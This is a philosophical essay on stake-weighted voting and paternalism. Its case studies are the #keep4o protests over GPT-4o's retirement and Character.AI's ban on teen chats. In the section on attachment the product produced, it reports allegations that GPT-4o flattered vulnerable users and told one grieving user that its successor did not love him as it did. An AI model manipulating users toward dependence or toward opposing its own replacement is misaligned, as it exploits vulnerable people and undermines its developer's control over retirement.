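People protested on the social network X under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied the 1,482 English-language posts that 381 accounts made from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and coded all of them. About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13 percent described depending on it for work or similar tasks, and 6 percent did both.

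Lai also found that posts mentioning a loss of choice used the language of rights 28 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for other posts. Among the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced", the figure was 52 percent. Lai found no such link between loss of choice and the language of grief. So some of the anger was about how OpenAI had made the decision, and a better replacement model would not have removed it.

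Wu collected many more posts, 61,846 by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and used GPT-4o mini to sort them into categories. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent cited trust or the relationship, 31 percent its style and answers, 29 percent users' rights and 28 percent the lack of an equivalent alternative. A post could have two reasons. Among posts that made a demand, 46 percent called on OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42 percent called for continued access and only 1 percent called for compensation or similar redress. These percentages are provisional, because Wu has so far checked the model's sorting of reasons on only 200 posts and has not checked its sorting of demands.

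Both studies count posts, so someone who posted a hundred times counts a hundred times, much as she would if votes were weighted by effort. In Wu's data, the average account wrote about ten posts. A petition counts each signer once, and the main one had over 21,000 signatures by mid-February, according to *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o and Users Are Mourning Its 'Death'* (Small, 2026). By October it had 23,930. Other users threatened to cancel their subscriptions, and about thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco office.

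OpenAI says it brought the model back in August because of feedback from some of its Plus and Pro subscribers. That channel favors people who pay, because free users have no subscription to cancel. It misses people who don't use X, as well as those who stopped using GPT-4o and felt better, who have no reason to campaign. Large organisations can protect themselves through contracts, as Wu points out, so they have less need to protest.

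### Who had something at stake

The people affected fall into at least four groups, and some people belong to more than one.

| Group | What we know about their stake | What we know about their intensity | What nobody measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attached users | They reported losing a companion, emotional support or a working partner | Very high among those who posted | How they were doing months later |
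| Users whom the attachment may harm | GPT-4o gave worse answers in risky conversations | Probably high, and in favour of keeping the model | How many there were, and whether losing the model helped them |
| Users who did not notice | Probably tiny, since ChatGPT went on working | Close to zero | Whether they minded others keeping GPT-4o |
| Families | Potentially enormous, if what some of them allege is true | High among those who have sued | The views of families who thought the model helped a relative |

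Most of what is known about the last group comes from lawsuits, whose claims remain allegations. *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes nearly a dozen suits centred on GPT-4o. The plaintiffs claim that its flattery drew users into delusions, self-harm and in some cases suicide. *From murders to suicides* (Hindustan Times) reports that OpenAI denied responsibility in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, and blamed any harm on his misuse of ChatGPT.

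OpenAI says a court has since brought a number of mental health cases together in one California proceeding. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number of coordinated cases at 33 on 1 December 2026, when the proceedings were still under way. Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits in October, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

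### Four ways of counting

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 users, ten choose GPT-4o each day, which matches the share OpenAI reported. All the other numbers here are invented, including the split between users the model helps and users it harms.

| Group | People | Better option for them | Stake of each | Option they want | Intensity of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users whom GPT-4o helps | 8 | keep | 5 | keep | 5 |
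| Users whom it harms | 2 | retire | 15 | keep | 5 |
| Relatives of those two | 4 | retire | 3 | retire | 5 |
| Everyone else | 9,990 | retire | 0.0005 | retire | 0.0005 |

The small stake of everyone else stands for OpenAI's claim that retiring old models lets it improve the ones that most people use.

| Basis of the count | For keeping GPT-4o | For retiring it | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 10 | 9,994 | retire |
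| Votes weighted by intensity | 10 × 5 = 50 | 4 × 5 + 5 = 25 | keep |
| Votes weighted by stake | 8 × 5 + 2 × 15 = 70 | 4 × 3 + 5 = 17 | keep |
| Stakes added up according to people's interests | 8 × 5 = 40 | 2 × 15 + 4 × 3 + 5 = 47 | retire |

The result of an equal vote depends on whether the 9,990 people who don't use GPT-4o vote against it. OpenAI's figure measures which model people chose for themselves, and someone who chooses GPT-5.2 may be happy for others to keep GPT-4o. If only 14 people voted, 10 for GPT-4o and 4 against, the model would be kept. To predict the result, we would need to know how other users feel about GPT-4o remaining available, and they might want to know what it costs to maintain.

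Weighting by intensity favors keeping the model, but with ten relatives instead of four, the count would be 55 to 50 for retirement. Retirement would also win if the ten users' feelings fell by more than half within a few months. The campaign was still going eight months after the retirement, but that shows only that some people still cared.

Weighting votes by stake fails here in a way it did not in the voice assistant example. The two people whom the model harms have the most at stake, so they get the heaviest votes, and they use them to keep the model. The same is true of Angell and Huseby's badly off man, whose vote gained weight as his mistake hurt him more. Officials could avoid this result only by also deciding which option is better for each person, and then they would not need that person's vote.

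If officials did that, the outcome would depend on how many users GPT-4o harms, which nobody knows. Suppose it harms one user instead of two, and she has two relatives. The total is then 45 to 26 for keeping it. Retirement might also fail to help the people it is meant to protect. They may become just as attached to another company's chatbot, or the sudden loss may leave them worse off.

A stake also depends on which options are available. From September 2025, OpenAI could switch a sensitive conversation to a different model even if the user had selected GPT-4o. If switching reduced the harm to the two users from 15 to 10 each, keeping GPT-4o with that safeguard would beat retiring it by 40 to 37. Some of the people who campaigned to keep the model strongly opposed the switching, although it is the option that best protects vulnerable users without retiring GPT-4o.

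### Losing a companion

Losing a companion can be a real stake even if the companion is a program, since a person may have relied on it every evening. Months of grief would count towards a stake even for Brighouse and Fleurbaey. Grief is painful even when it is unwise. If a landlord evicts a man from a flat he loves, we accept that he has lost something without first asking whether his love of the flat is rational.

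Some losses do not depend on treating the model as a friend. One person in Lai's study used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a huge blow. 量子位 cites a Forbes report that autistic users relied on it to sort out their emotions and find words for them. Their stake resembles that of the people who stammer, since they may lose an ability that others take for granted. Under Angell's life plan principle, business users and autistic users might both have earned a say if the model had become central enough to projects they had freely chosen.

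Replacing the model with a better one may not make up for any of this. In the posts Lai's study examined, some users said that their companion existed only in GPT-4o and could not move to another model. OpenAI responded with settings for warmth and enthusiasm. It could have asked users whether these replaced what they had lost. Someone who wanted a friendly tone might have answered differently from someone who had spent a year developing a character with the model.

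These losses also give people a stake in how a company retires a model. Lai recommends archives, optional access to older models and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. 量子位 reports that Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026, so at least one company has found continued access practical.

### Attachment that the product produced

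The best argument against giving extra weight to users' attachment to GPT-4o is that the model helped create it. Developers train chatbots to give answers people like, and people often like agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. If a model flatters a lonely man every night, his strong wish to keep it is much better evidence that the flattery worked than that his life is going better.

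Austin Gordon, aged 40, stopped using ChatGPT for several days after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. According to transcripts in his family's lawsuit, reported by Harrison Dupré, he told the restored GPT-4o that he felt he had "lost something", and it generated a reply claiming that GPT-5 did not love him as GPT-4o did. He later killed himself. If the transcripts are accurate, GPT-4o was giving a user reasons to prefer it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern.

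Extra voice for attachment would also encourage companies to make users dependent. If a regulator held a vote on limiting companion chatbots and weighted it by how strongly people felt, the company whose chatbot created the most dependence would have the most votes on its side. A casino could similarly defend itself by pointing to how badly its heaviest gamblers want it to stay open.

This argument shows that strong attachment to a product is weak evidence of a person's interests, but not that the attachment is against her interests. People rarely choose what causes their attachments, and a friendship that began because two people happened to sit together can still be good for both. A better test is whether the person would still want the model if she knew how its training had shaped its answers, and if she had spent some time away from it.

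There is a little evidence on this in Wu's data, where 13 percent of the posts that made a demand opposed the way others portrayed the users, for instance as addicted or delusional. The people who wrote them had clearly met the objection and still wanted the model. But they were committed campaigners, and someone dependent on a product may also deny it. A work project is easier to assess because its results exist outside the conversation. The user with the creative business can point to what she made with GPT-4o and compare it with what she makes now.

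OpenAI could have learned more by offering a random half of the users who still chose GPT-4o an extra three months with it, then comparing the two halves on mood, sleep, time spent with other people and use of rival chatbots. Those who lost the model might have been lonelier for a week but better off by the third month, or they might not have recovered. Outsiders have clinicians' ratings of answers and users' own accounts, with little evidence linking the two. OpenAI also had lawsuits to fight and older models to maintain, so its judgment of users' interests was hardly impartial.

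### Character.AI and users under 18

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, made a similar judgment about teenagers. On 29 October 2025, after several lawsuits had accused it of endangering children, it announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The ban would affect about 10 percent of its 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, says it took effect on 25 November.

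Character.AI's age limit overrode the preferences of a much larger group than the withdrawal of GPT-4o did, on less specific evidence. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat "might affect teens, even when content controls work perfectly". It said it had considered feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents, but did not list teenagers among them. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child safety advocates still praised the decision, and the doubts it describes were about the age checks and other possible harms from chatbots.

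People accept this more readily because the users are minors. Adults already decide for children about school, medicine and bedtime, and the objection to paternalism is about overriding competent people. A 15-year-old's strong wish to keep talking to a character counts for less as evidence of her interests than an adult's wish would. The difference is one of degree, since a 17-year-old may understand the product better than many adults. Treating minors differently also depends on sorting users correctly by age, because a mistake in either direction gives someone the wrong treatment.

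The attachment still matters, even if it gives the teenager no say over the ban. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids in Wake of Chatbot Ban*, a bioethics professor at Berkeley warned that cutting young people off from a companion too quickly could put them at risk of self-harm or suicide. The most attached teenagers may therefore benefit most from a slower withdrawal, even when ending the chats is right for them.

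## Is it paternalistic to judge someone else's stake?

People usually object to paternalism when someone treats a competent adult like a child. A company that ends a teenager's chats for her own good doesn't do this, because she is a child. Organisers who weight votes by stake seem open to the objection, because they decide how much a rule matters to other adults, sometimes against what those adults say. Whether the objection is fair depends on what paternalism is and how far the organisers go.

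### Two accounts of paternalism

Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interference with a person's liberty of action for reasons that refer only to that person's welfare, needs, interests or values. (Ronald Dworkin is the one who wrote about expensive tastes.) Under Gerald Dworkin's later entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also titled *Paternalism* (2002), one person acts paternalistically toward another when he interferes with her liberty or autonomy, does so without her consent, and does so only because he believes it will make her better off or promote her interests or values. Laws that require motorcyclists to wear helmets are a standard example.

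Dworkin admits that the condition about liberty is hard to pin down. He imagines a father who doubts that one of his children can handle money and leaves her share to a sibling to spend in her interest. She had no right to the money, so he may not have restricted her liberty, yet his decision looks clearly paternalistic.

Begon's *Recent Work on: Paternalism* sets out Jonathan Quong's account, on which an act is paternalistic if the agent is trying to improve someone's welfare or advance her values in a decision she faces, and acts because he doubts that she would make the right decision or manage the situation well, even with the relevant information. Such an act need not restrict anyone's liberty. In Quong's example, he refuses to lend someone £50 for fear that the money will be spent on heroin. Quong thinks paternalistic acts are presumptively wrong because they treat an adult as if she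 could not plan her own life and pursue her own idea of what is good.

The two accounts can differ on whether a company is paternalistic when it withdraws a chatbot because it thinks adults can't manage their attachment to it. Users have no right to the product, so it is doubtful whether the company has interfered with their liberty, but it has acted on a low opinion of their judgment. If the company instead withdraws the chatbot because few people use it, which was OpenAI's main stated reason for retiring GPT-4o, the withdrawal isn't paternalistic on either account.

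### Judging size, judging direction and overriding a vote

People who object to outsiders judging stakes often have three different acts in mind. An organiser can judge how much a decision affects someone, judge which option is better for her, or override her vote.

| Act | Example | On Dworkin's account | On Quong's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging size | This user has ten times as much at stake in the pause as most people | Not paternalistic, since she votes as she likes | Usually not, unless the organisers raise her weight for her own sake because they doubt her judgment |
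| Judging direction | The long pause is better for her | Not paternalistic while it remains an opinion | Not paternalistic until someone acts on it |
| Overriding her vote | She votes for the short pause, and the organisers count her vote for the long one | Paternalistic if they do it only for her good | Paternalistic if they do it for her good because they doubt her judgment |

Under stake weighting, a woman who stammers can still use all five units of her weight to vote for quick replies. Estimating that she has a lot to lose doesn't imply that she is bad at running her life.

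The ninety fluent users of the voice assistant might object that their votes used to count equally and now count for less. Even if this counts as interference, the organisers did it because ten people would lose 5 each if the ninety had their way, not for the ninety's own good. Weighting by stake settles whose claim is stronger in a conflict between people, much as a law against dumping waste in a neighbour's garden does.

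The reason for giving someone a heavy weight is more mixed, because the weight benefits her. But paternalism means protecting a person from her own choices, and the weight protects her from the other voters. She could demand the weight herself, as something the other users owe her.

This reply is weaker if she has said that she doesn't want the extra votes. Begon reports that Seana Shiffrin, another philosopher, thinks it can be paternalistic even to give people options that they have asked not to have. On that view, organisers who press extra votes on a woman who says the pause hardly matters to her are treating her paternalistically, although she can leave the votes unused. It also matters why they do it. If she is the housing applicant who has never heard of the AI model that ranks her, they are making up for missing information, and Quong does not count that as doubting her judgment.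 If she knows everything they know and still says the pause hardly matters to her, they are putting their own view of her life ahead of hers.

As in the pause vote, estimating how much someone has at stake often involves an opinion about which outcome would be better for them, unless the estimate is based on something else, such as how many hours a day they depend on the assistant.

Someone may also act on such an opinion without changing the vote. Shiffrin thinks reasoned persuasion respects a person's agency, but George Tsai argues that giving reasons can be paternalistic if it pre-empts the person's own thinking. A leaflet explaining both pauses to every user is probably harmless. But if the organisers wrote only to users who stammer the day before the vote, explaining why the long pause was better for them, they would be acting on doubts about those users' judgment.

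The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes mistakes about means from mistakes about ends. A woman who wants above all to finish her sentences but votes for the short pause because she misread the ballot has made a mistake about means. A woman who stammers but cares more about quick replies than about finishing her sentences has different ends, and many people who would correct the first woman would leave the second alone.

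John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge suggests how to tell an informed choice from an uninformed one. Under soft paternalism, we may stop him to find out whether he knows the bridge is unsafe, but if he does, we must let him go. Organisers can do something similar by asking every voter, "You have chosen the short pause, which will interrupt people who stop mid-sentence. Is that what you want?" and then counting whatever each voter confirms. Because everyone gets the question, nobody has to look at how particular people voted.

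Ignoring a woman's vote, or counting it for the option she rejected, meets all three of Dworkin's conditions for paternalism if the organisers do it only for her sake. They may also have other people in mind, such as the families of users whom a chatbot harms, and Dworkin asks whether "only" is too strict for such cases. By contrast, if ninety people outvote ten, the ninety get what they want but do not decide what is good for the ten.

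Brighouse and Fleurbaey give a reason against overriding votes that fits their own theory. People have an interest in being recognised as autonomous and in conducting their own lives, and any full account of what is good for them includes both. Suppose the long pause would raise a woman's level by 5, but she wants the short one and would resent anyone who reversed her vote. If the insult and the loss of control lower her level by 2, overriding her vote still leaves her 3 better off. If they lower it by 6, she ends up 1 worse off than if her vote had stood. Dworkin notes that once a person's good includes respect for her as an independent agent, we can't settle whether paternalism benefits her by looking only at health, income or length of life.

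### When a low weight insults someone

Giving someone's vote little weight can be demeaning without being paternalistic. Suppose the organisers of a vote on whether chatbots may write horror stories give almost no weight to a man who is outraged by what other adults read. They are not acting for his good, so neither Dworkin nor Quong would call this paternalism, but he may still take it to mean that his convictions don't matter.

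Shiffrin's account comes closer to his complaint. She thinks a paternalist substitutes his own judgment for another person's, on a matter that is legitimately hers to control, because he assumes his judgment is better. He need not be trying to help her. In one of Shiffrin's examples, a conference participant interrupts someone's question to put it more eloquently. Begon notes that few philosophers share Shiffrin's intuitions about such cases, and that Shiffrin gives no account of which matters are a person's own to control.

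In a vote, though, we can separate some judgments about what people owe one another from judgments about what matters in a person's life. Telling the man that other people's reading gives him little claim over what they may read is a judgment of the first kind, which he can't settle alone. He has a good case for the final word, however, on whether something is really important in his own life. Scanlon's monument builder can accept that strangers owe him little help with his monument without accepting that it is trivial. Organisers who publish weights should give the first kind of reason and avoid the second, but they can't always do so under a theory of objective goods, which may imply that the thing a person cares about most does her no good.

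An old argument against paternalism is that each person is the best judge of her own good. Quong rejects it because people can have unrealistic goals, weak wills or poor information, and others sometimes see this more clearly. Sládeček's *What is wrong with anti-paternalism?* (2024) agrees about health and long-term well-being but defends a narrower version of the argument. Most people may think stamp collecting is trivial, yet if a collector says that it fills her with peace and joy, nobody else is better placed to judge. The same goes for someone who calms himself by counting blades of grass for fifteen minutes a day.

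If we apply this to AI, a user who spends her evenings inventing word puzzles with a chatbot knows better than any panel how much she would lose if a new rule spoiled them. Sládeček limits the argument to activities that don't harm or exhaust people or take up all their time, so it doesn't help much in the cases where outsiders most want to intervene, such as a user who talks to a chatbot all night.

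Quong would say that an outsider who judges a person's stake for her lowers her moral status. Turner (2024), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, denies this. Everyone makes mistakes about what is good for them, so saying that a person has made one does not imply that she is unable to choose. Equal moral status also never depended on people being equally good at choosing. Her social status can suffer, though, since other people may think less of someone whom an authority treats as a poor judge of her own life. Turner concludes that a general rule from a distant state is less insulting than the same judgment from a friend, provided that those in charge don't show contempt for the people it covers. For voting weights, this is a reason to publish the rule that sets them and keep each person's number private.

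### A competence threshold and trustees

Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer part of the objection by separating stake from competence. People differ in how well they recognise and promote their own interests, and in theory their power could vary with this ability. Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow this only where there is a publicly defensible way to measure the ability, and they think there is none among ordinary adults. They therefore set a threshold of competence above which organisers may not distinguish between people's abilities, so a muddled voter and a shrewd one with the same stake have the same weight.

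Children are below the threshold, and age is a defensible measure for them. An age limit misjudges some children, but a child risks more by getting a right too early than by getting it a little too late. It also stigmatises no one, because most children mature at similar ages. Excluding people with cognitive disabilities does stigmatise them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think this exclusion is inevitable for those who can't assess their own interests at all, but suspect that modern societies exclude too many of those who can. They also object to taking the vote from criminals, who still have a stake in many political decisions, especially those that will affect them after their release.

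The interests of people below the threshold count in full. Brighouse and Fleurbaey ground the proportionality principle in a more basic one, that everyone should have her interests effectively represented in proportion to her stakes. Respect and autonomy then require people to represent themselves wherever possible. A partly competent person gets power in proportion to her competence, and the rest of her share goes to a trustee, the person most likely to take correct account of her interests.

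Suppose a company holds a vote on late-night chats, a 15-year-old has a stake of 4, and the organisers treat her as three-quarters competent. She casts 3 units herself and her trustee casts 1. If they agree, her full stake counts. If they disagree, the two votes partly cancel and leave 2 units on her side. In general, a stake of s and a competence of c leave

s × (2c − 1)

in favour of what the young person wants. At a competence of one half this is zero, so whenever she and her trustee disagree, a decision that may matter a great deal to her goes ahead as if she had no stake in it. Giving the whole weight to one of them would avoid that but lose the compromise.

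The trustee doesn't have to be a parent, either. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think parents are usually well placed to judge their child's short-term interests but have no special insight into the child's long-term political interests, which the whole electorate can represent. They also don't want parents of large families to have more political power than people with no children. For a chatbot used by teenagers, this suggests that parents might speak about sleep and homework, while someone else speaks about how a childhood spent talking to machines affects people by the time they are thirty.

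A threshold can itself be paternalistic. Begon warns that the people who set it may build in their existing mistrust of certain groups, or of anyone who makes choices they dislike, and that even people rightly judged incompetent may be entitled to some freedom of action. Competence also comes in degrees, yet a threshold can treat people just above and just below it very differently. Sharing voting weight with a trustee reduces this problem, because someone just below the threshold loses only a small part of her vote. But if attachment to a chatbot became a ground for placing adults below the threshold, the organisers could override the people who wanted to keep it by transferring their votes.

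### People who have learned to expect little

The threshold doesn't help with competent adults who have learned from their circumstances not to want much. Philosophers call such wants *adaptive preferences*, and Jon Elster made the idea famous with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes without noticing the change, unlike someone who deliberately trains herself to live simply.

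Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in India who had no reliable supply of clean water, but who had not thought of their situation as unhealthy or unjust until a government programme showed them alternatives. A survey of how strongly they wanted clean water would have found a weak preference. Nussbaum considers their stake enormous because she judges it by a list of things every person should be able to do and be, such as living in good health, whether or not they currently ask for them. She wants governments to secure these opportunities and let each person decide whether to use them. Weighting votes by stake is similar, because an outsider's theory determines how much say each voter gets, but the voter still decides how to vote.

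In the running example, suppose that after years of machines cutting them off, the ten people who stammer report an intensity of 1 instead of 3. Their side of the intensity count falls from 30 to 10, even though the assistant interrupts them as often as before. Such a count may give people less voice the worse they have been treated and the longer it has gone on.

Adaptation can affect a vote in two ways, and extra weight corrects only one. If a woman still votes for the long pause but has stopped caring much, weighting her vote by stake restores the influence she lost through resignation. If she has come to believe that people who stammer shouldn't hold up others, and votes for the short pause, the extra weight makes things worse for her. Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention the second problem only in a note, where they call it particularly difficult. They give the example of women who expressly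 support decisions that confirm their own subordination, and ask, without answering, what the proper democratic attitude would be.

Serene Khader recommends asking the people concerned. She treats a preference as suspect if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, arose in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and there is reason to think the person would change it under better conditions. An outsider then has a reason to talk to the person, and may learn that the preference made sense. A woman who eats last in a poor household may know exactly what she is giving up, and may do it to protect her children or keep her husband's goodwill. Khader doesn't assume that such a woman lacks autonomy.

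Begon also cautions against dismissing the preferences of marginalised and vulnerable groups as "merely adaptive". The label is easy to misuse because a panel can treat any disagreement as a sign of adaptation. If disabled users prefer a blunt assistant to the gentle one that the panel designed for them, the panel can say that they have grown used to rudeness. Correcting for adaptation is therefore the part of judging stakes closest to what Quong condemns, because the organisers act for people's good on the ground that those people have misjudged their own lives. The correction is safer when it only adds weight and when it rests on evidence other than the preference itself, such as a count of interruptions.

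### Patients, the public and NICE

Health economists have long compared how patients and the general public rate the same state of health, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is no better than being dead. In often-quoted figures from a 1970s study, members of the public rated life on kidney dialysis at about 0.39, while dialysis patients rated it at about 0.56. In another much-cited comparison, people without a colostomy (an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body) rated life with one at about 0.80, while people who had one rated it at about 0.92. Later reviews that pooled many such comparisons found smaller gaps on average, and some found none, so the size of the gap depends on the illness and on how researchers ask the question.

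There are several possible explanations for the gap, and they don't all favour the same side. Healthy people may be wrong because they picture the shock of becoming ill and forget that they would adjust. Patients may have found new pleasures and ways of doing things, so their lives really are better than outsiders suppose. But patients may instead have lowered their standards, and use 0.56 to mean "good for someone on dialysis".

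It would be natural to think that the higher rating is the more generous one to patients. That depends on the decision:

| | Using the public's rating (0.39) | Using patients' rating (0.56) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a year in full health instead of a year on dialysis | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Value of an extra year of life on dialysis | 0.39 | 0.56 |

When patients say they are coping well, a cure looks less valuable and keeping them alive looks more valuable. The public's gloomier view has the opposite effect. An outsider who exaggerates how bad a disability is may therefore overstate disabled people's stake in decisions about a cure and understate their stake in decisions about life-saving treatment.

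In its standard method, England's health-technology body, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), has patients describe their own health but relies on the general public to judge how bad each condition is. Patients fill in a questionnaire called EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. NICE then takes the value of each combination of answers from surveys of the United Kingdom public.

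Supporters of this method point out that the public pays for the health service, that any member of the public may need it, and that a patient group has an interest in the result. Critics reply that people are poor judges of lives they haven't led. Asking the public still leaves the judgment to outsiders, but it replaces a few officials with a large sample of people who know the ratings could apply to them. Angell and Huseby's voting weights and equivalent income both rely instead on the affected person's own view.

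Suppose the assistant keeps interrupting ten people who stammer. A panel of fluent speakers rates life with the interruptions at 4, while the ten, who have got used to them, rate it at 6. Both groups rate life with the long pause at 9, so each of the ten has a stake of 5 by the panel's ratings and 3 by their own. With 45 on the other side, the long pause wins by 50 to 45 on the panel's ratings but loses by 45 to 30 on the ten's own.

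Rosa Terlazzo's work on adaptive preferences suggests that both ratings may be right. She argues that the life a person has adapted to can be good for her now, given who she has become, even though her earlier self would have done better to become someone else. A man who has stammered since childhood and built his life around writing may lose only 3, while a woman who begins to stammer after a stroke next year, when the company's rule is still in force, may lose 5 or more. So the organisers have to decide whether to measure the stakes of the people voting or of everyone the rule will affect.

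### What safeguards cost

Organisers can make the judging of stakes less insulting and less prone to error in several ways. Each of them costs something.

| Safeguard | What it guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weights attached to circumstances instead of persons | Inspecting or ranking individuals | Misses differences within a group |
| Estimates made by the affected group | Outsiders' ignorance | The group gains from a high estimate |
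| Published reasons | Hidden bias | Can expose or shame people |
| A right to contest | Mistakes about individuals | Favours the confident and persistent |
| Self-reports that can only raise a weight | Telling people that they care less than they say | Invites everyone to exaggerate |

Attaching a weight to a circumstance means giving 5 units to "anyone whose speech often pauses mid-sentence" without asking about anyone's life. Quong thinks such a general policy can be disrespectful because it ignores the differences between people. Turner replies that it is more respectful because it spares them scrutiny. But it can also be inaccurate enough to change the result. Suppose that eight of the ten people who stammer have a stake of 6 and want the long pause, the other two have a stake of 1 and want the short one, and everyone else gives the short pause 45 units. With exact weights, the long pause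 wins by 48 to 47. If all ten get the group's average of 5, the short pause wins by 55 to 40, because averaging takes weight from the eight with a large stake and gives it to the two with a small one.

The affected group knows things that a panel doesn't, though it also has an interest in the answer. If 110 fluent users took part, the short pause would be better by 55 to 50, but the ten could reverse the result by rating their own stake at 6. Organisers could ask the group to estimate facts that others can check, such as how often the assistant interrupts its members, or to estimate its stake before anyone knows which decisions the estimate will affect. As the dialysis ratings suggest, a group may just as easily underestimate its stake.

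Publishing the reasons for a weight lets the losing side see that it did not come from favouritism. A rule such as "users with a speech impairment have a weight of 5" reveals nothing about any one person, but naming those users would reveal a medical fact about each of them. Collecting such data is already intrusive, as Angell and Huseby acknowledge.

A right to contest helps the woman whose speech changed after a stroke and who doesn't fit the organisers' definition of a stammer. But people who appeal usually feel strongly, have time and write well, so strength of preference again affects who gets extra voice. Those who have learned to expect little won't appeal. An advocate who can appeal for them would help, but would also be another outsider who claims to know what they need.

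With the last safeguard, the organisers estimate each person's stake, each person may report a higher one, and the higher figure counts. Nobody is then told that her loss is smaller than she says, and someone who underrates her loss keeps the organisers' estimate. But one person's extra weight reduces everyone else's share. If each of the ninety fluent users reports 0.6 instead of 0.5, the short pause wins by 54 to 50. Limiting increases to, say, a quarter of the original estimate reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If everyone claims the full quarter, the long pause still wins, by 62.5 to 56.25. If only the ninety do, the short pause wins by 56.25 to 50. Honest people lose to exaggerators unless the organisers ask for evidence, which means judging people's stakes again.

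For a rule like the length of a pause, I expect that assigning weights by circumstance and letting people contest them would settle most cases, since the relevant facts are easy to state and a doctor's letter or a short recording can prove them. Self-reports suit losses that outsiders can't see, such as the end of a long creative project with a particular model, but only with some limit on how large a loss people can claim.

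### Counting intensity also takes a judgment

An organiser who wants to avoid judging people's stakes could instead give extra voice according to how strongly people feel. Neither Dworkin nor Quong would call that paternalistic, since the organiser isn't acting for anyone's good or doubting anyone's competence. But it still rests on a judgment about what gives a person a claim to extra voice, and the people who vote may reject that judgment.

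Suppose two users stammer and the short pause would harm them equally. One is furious and reports 5. The other is calm by temperament and reports 1. Weighting by intensity gives the first five times the voice of the second. If the second asks why, the organiser can't say that her loss is smaller, only that voice depends on how strongly people feel and she doesn't feel strongly enough. She might reasonably answer that she has worked hard to keep machines from upsetting her and doesn't see why that should give her less voice.

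The organiser could say that well-being consists in getting what you want, so a weaker want means a smaller loss. But that is a theory of what makes her life go well, and counting intensity was supposed to avoid relying on one. He could say instead that he takes no view of her good and only wants a peaceful result, since furious people cause trouble. But then he is rewarding the capacity to cause trouble, and she has even less reason to accept the weight he gives her preference.

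A panel that estimates her stake may also get it wrong, and may be condescending about it. But she can dispute its estimate by showing how often the assistant cuts her off. If weight depends on strength of preference instead, she can get more only by being angrier or saying that she is.
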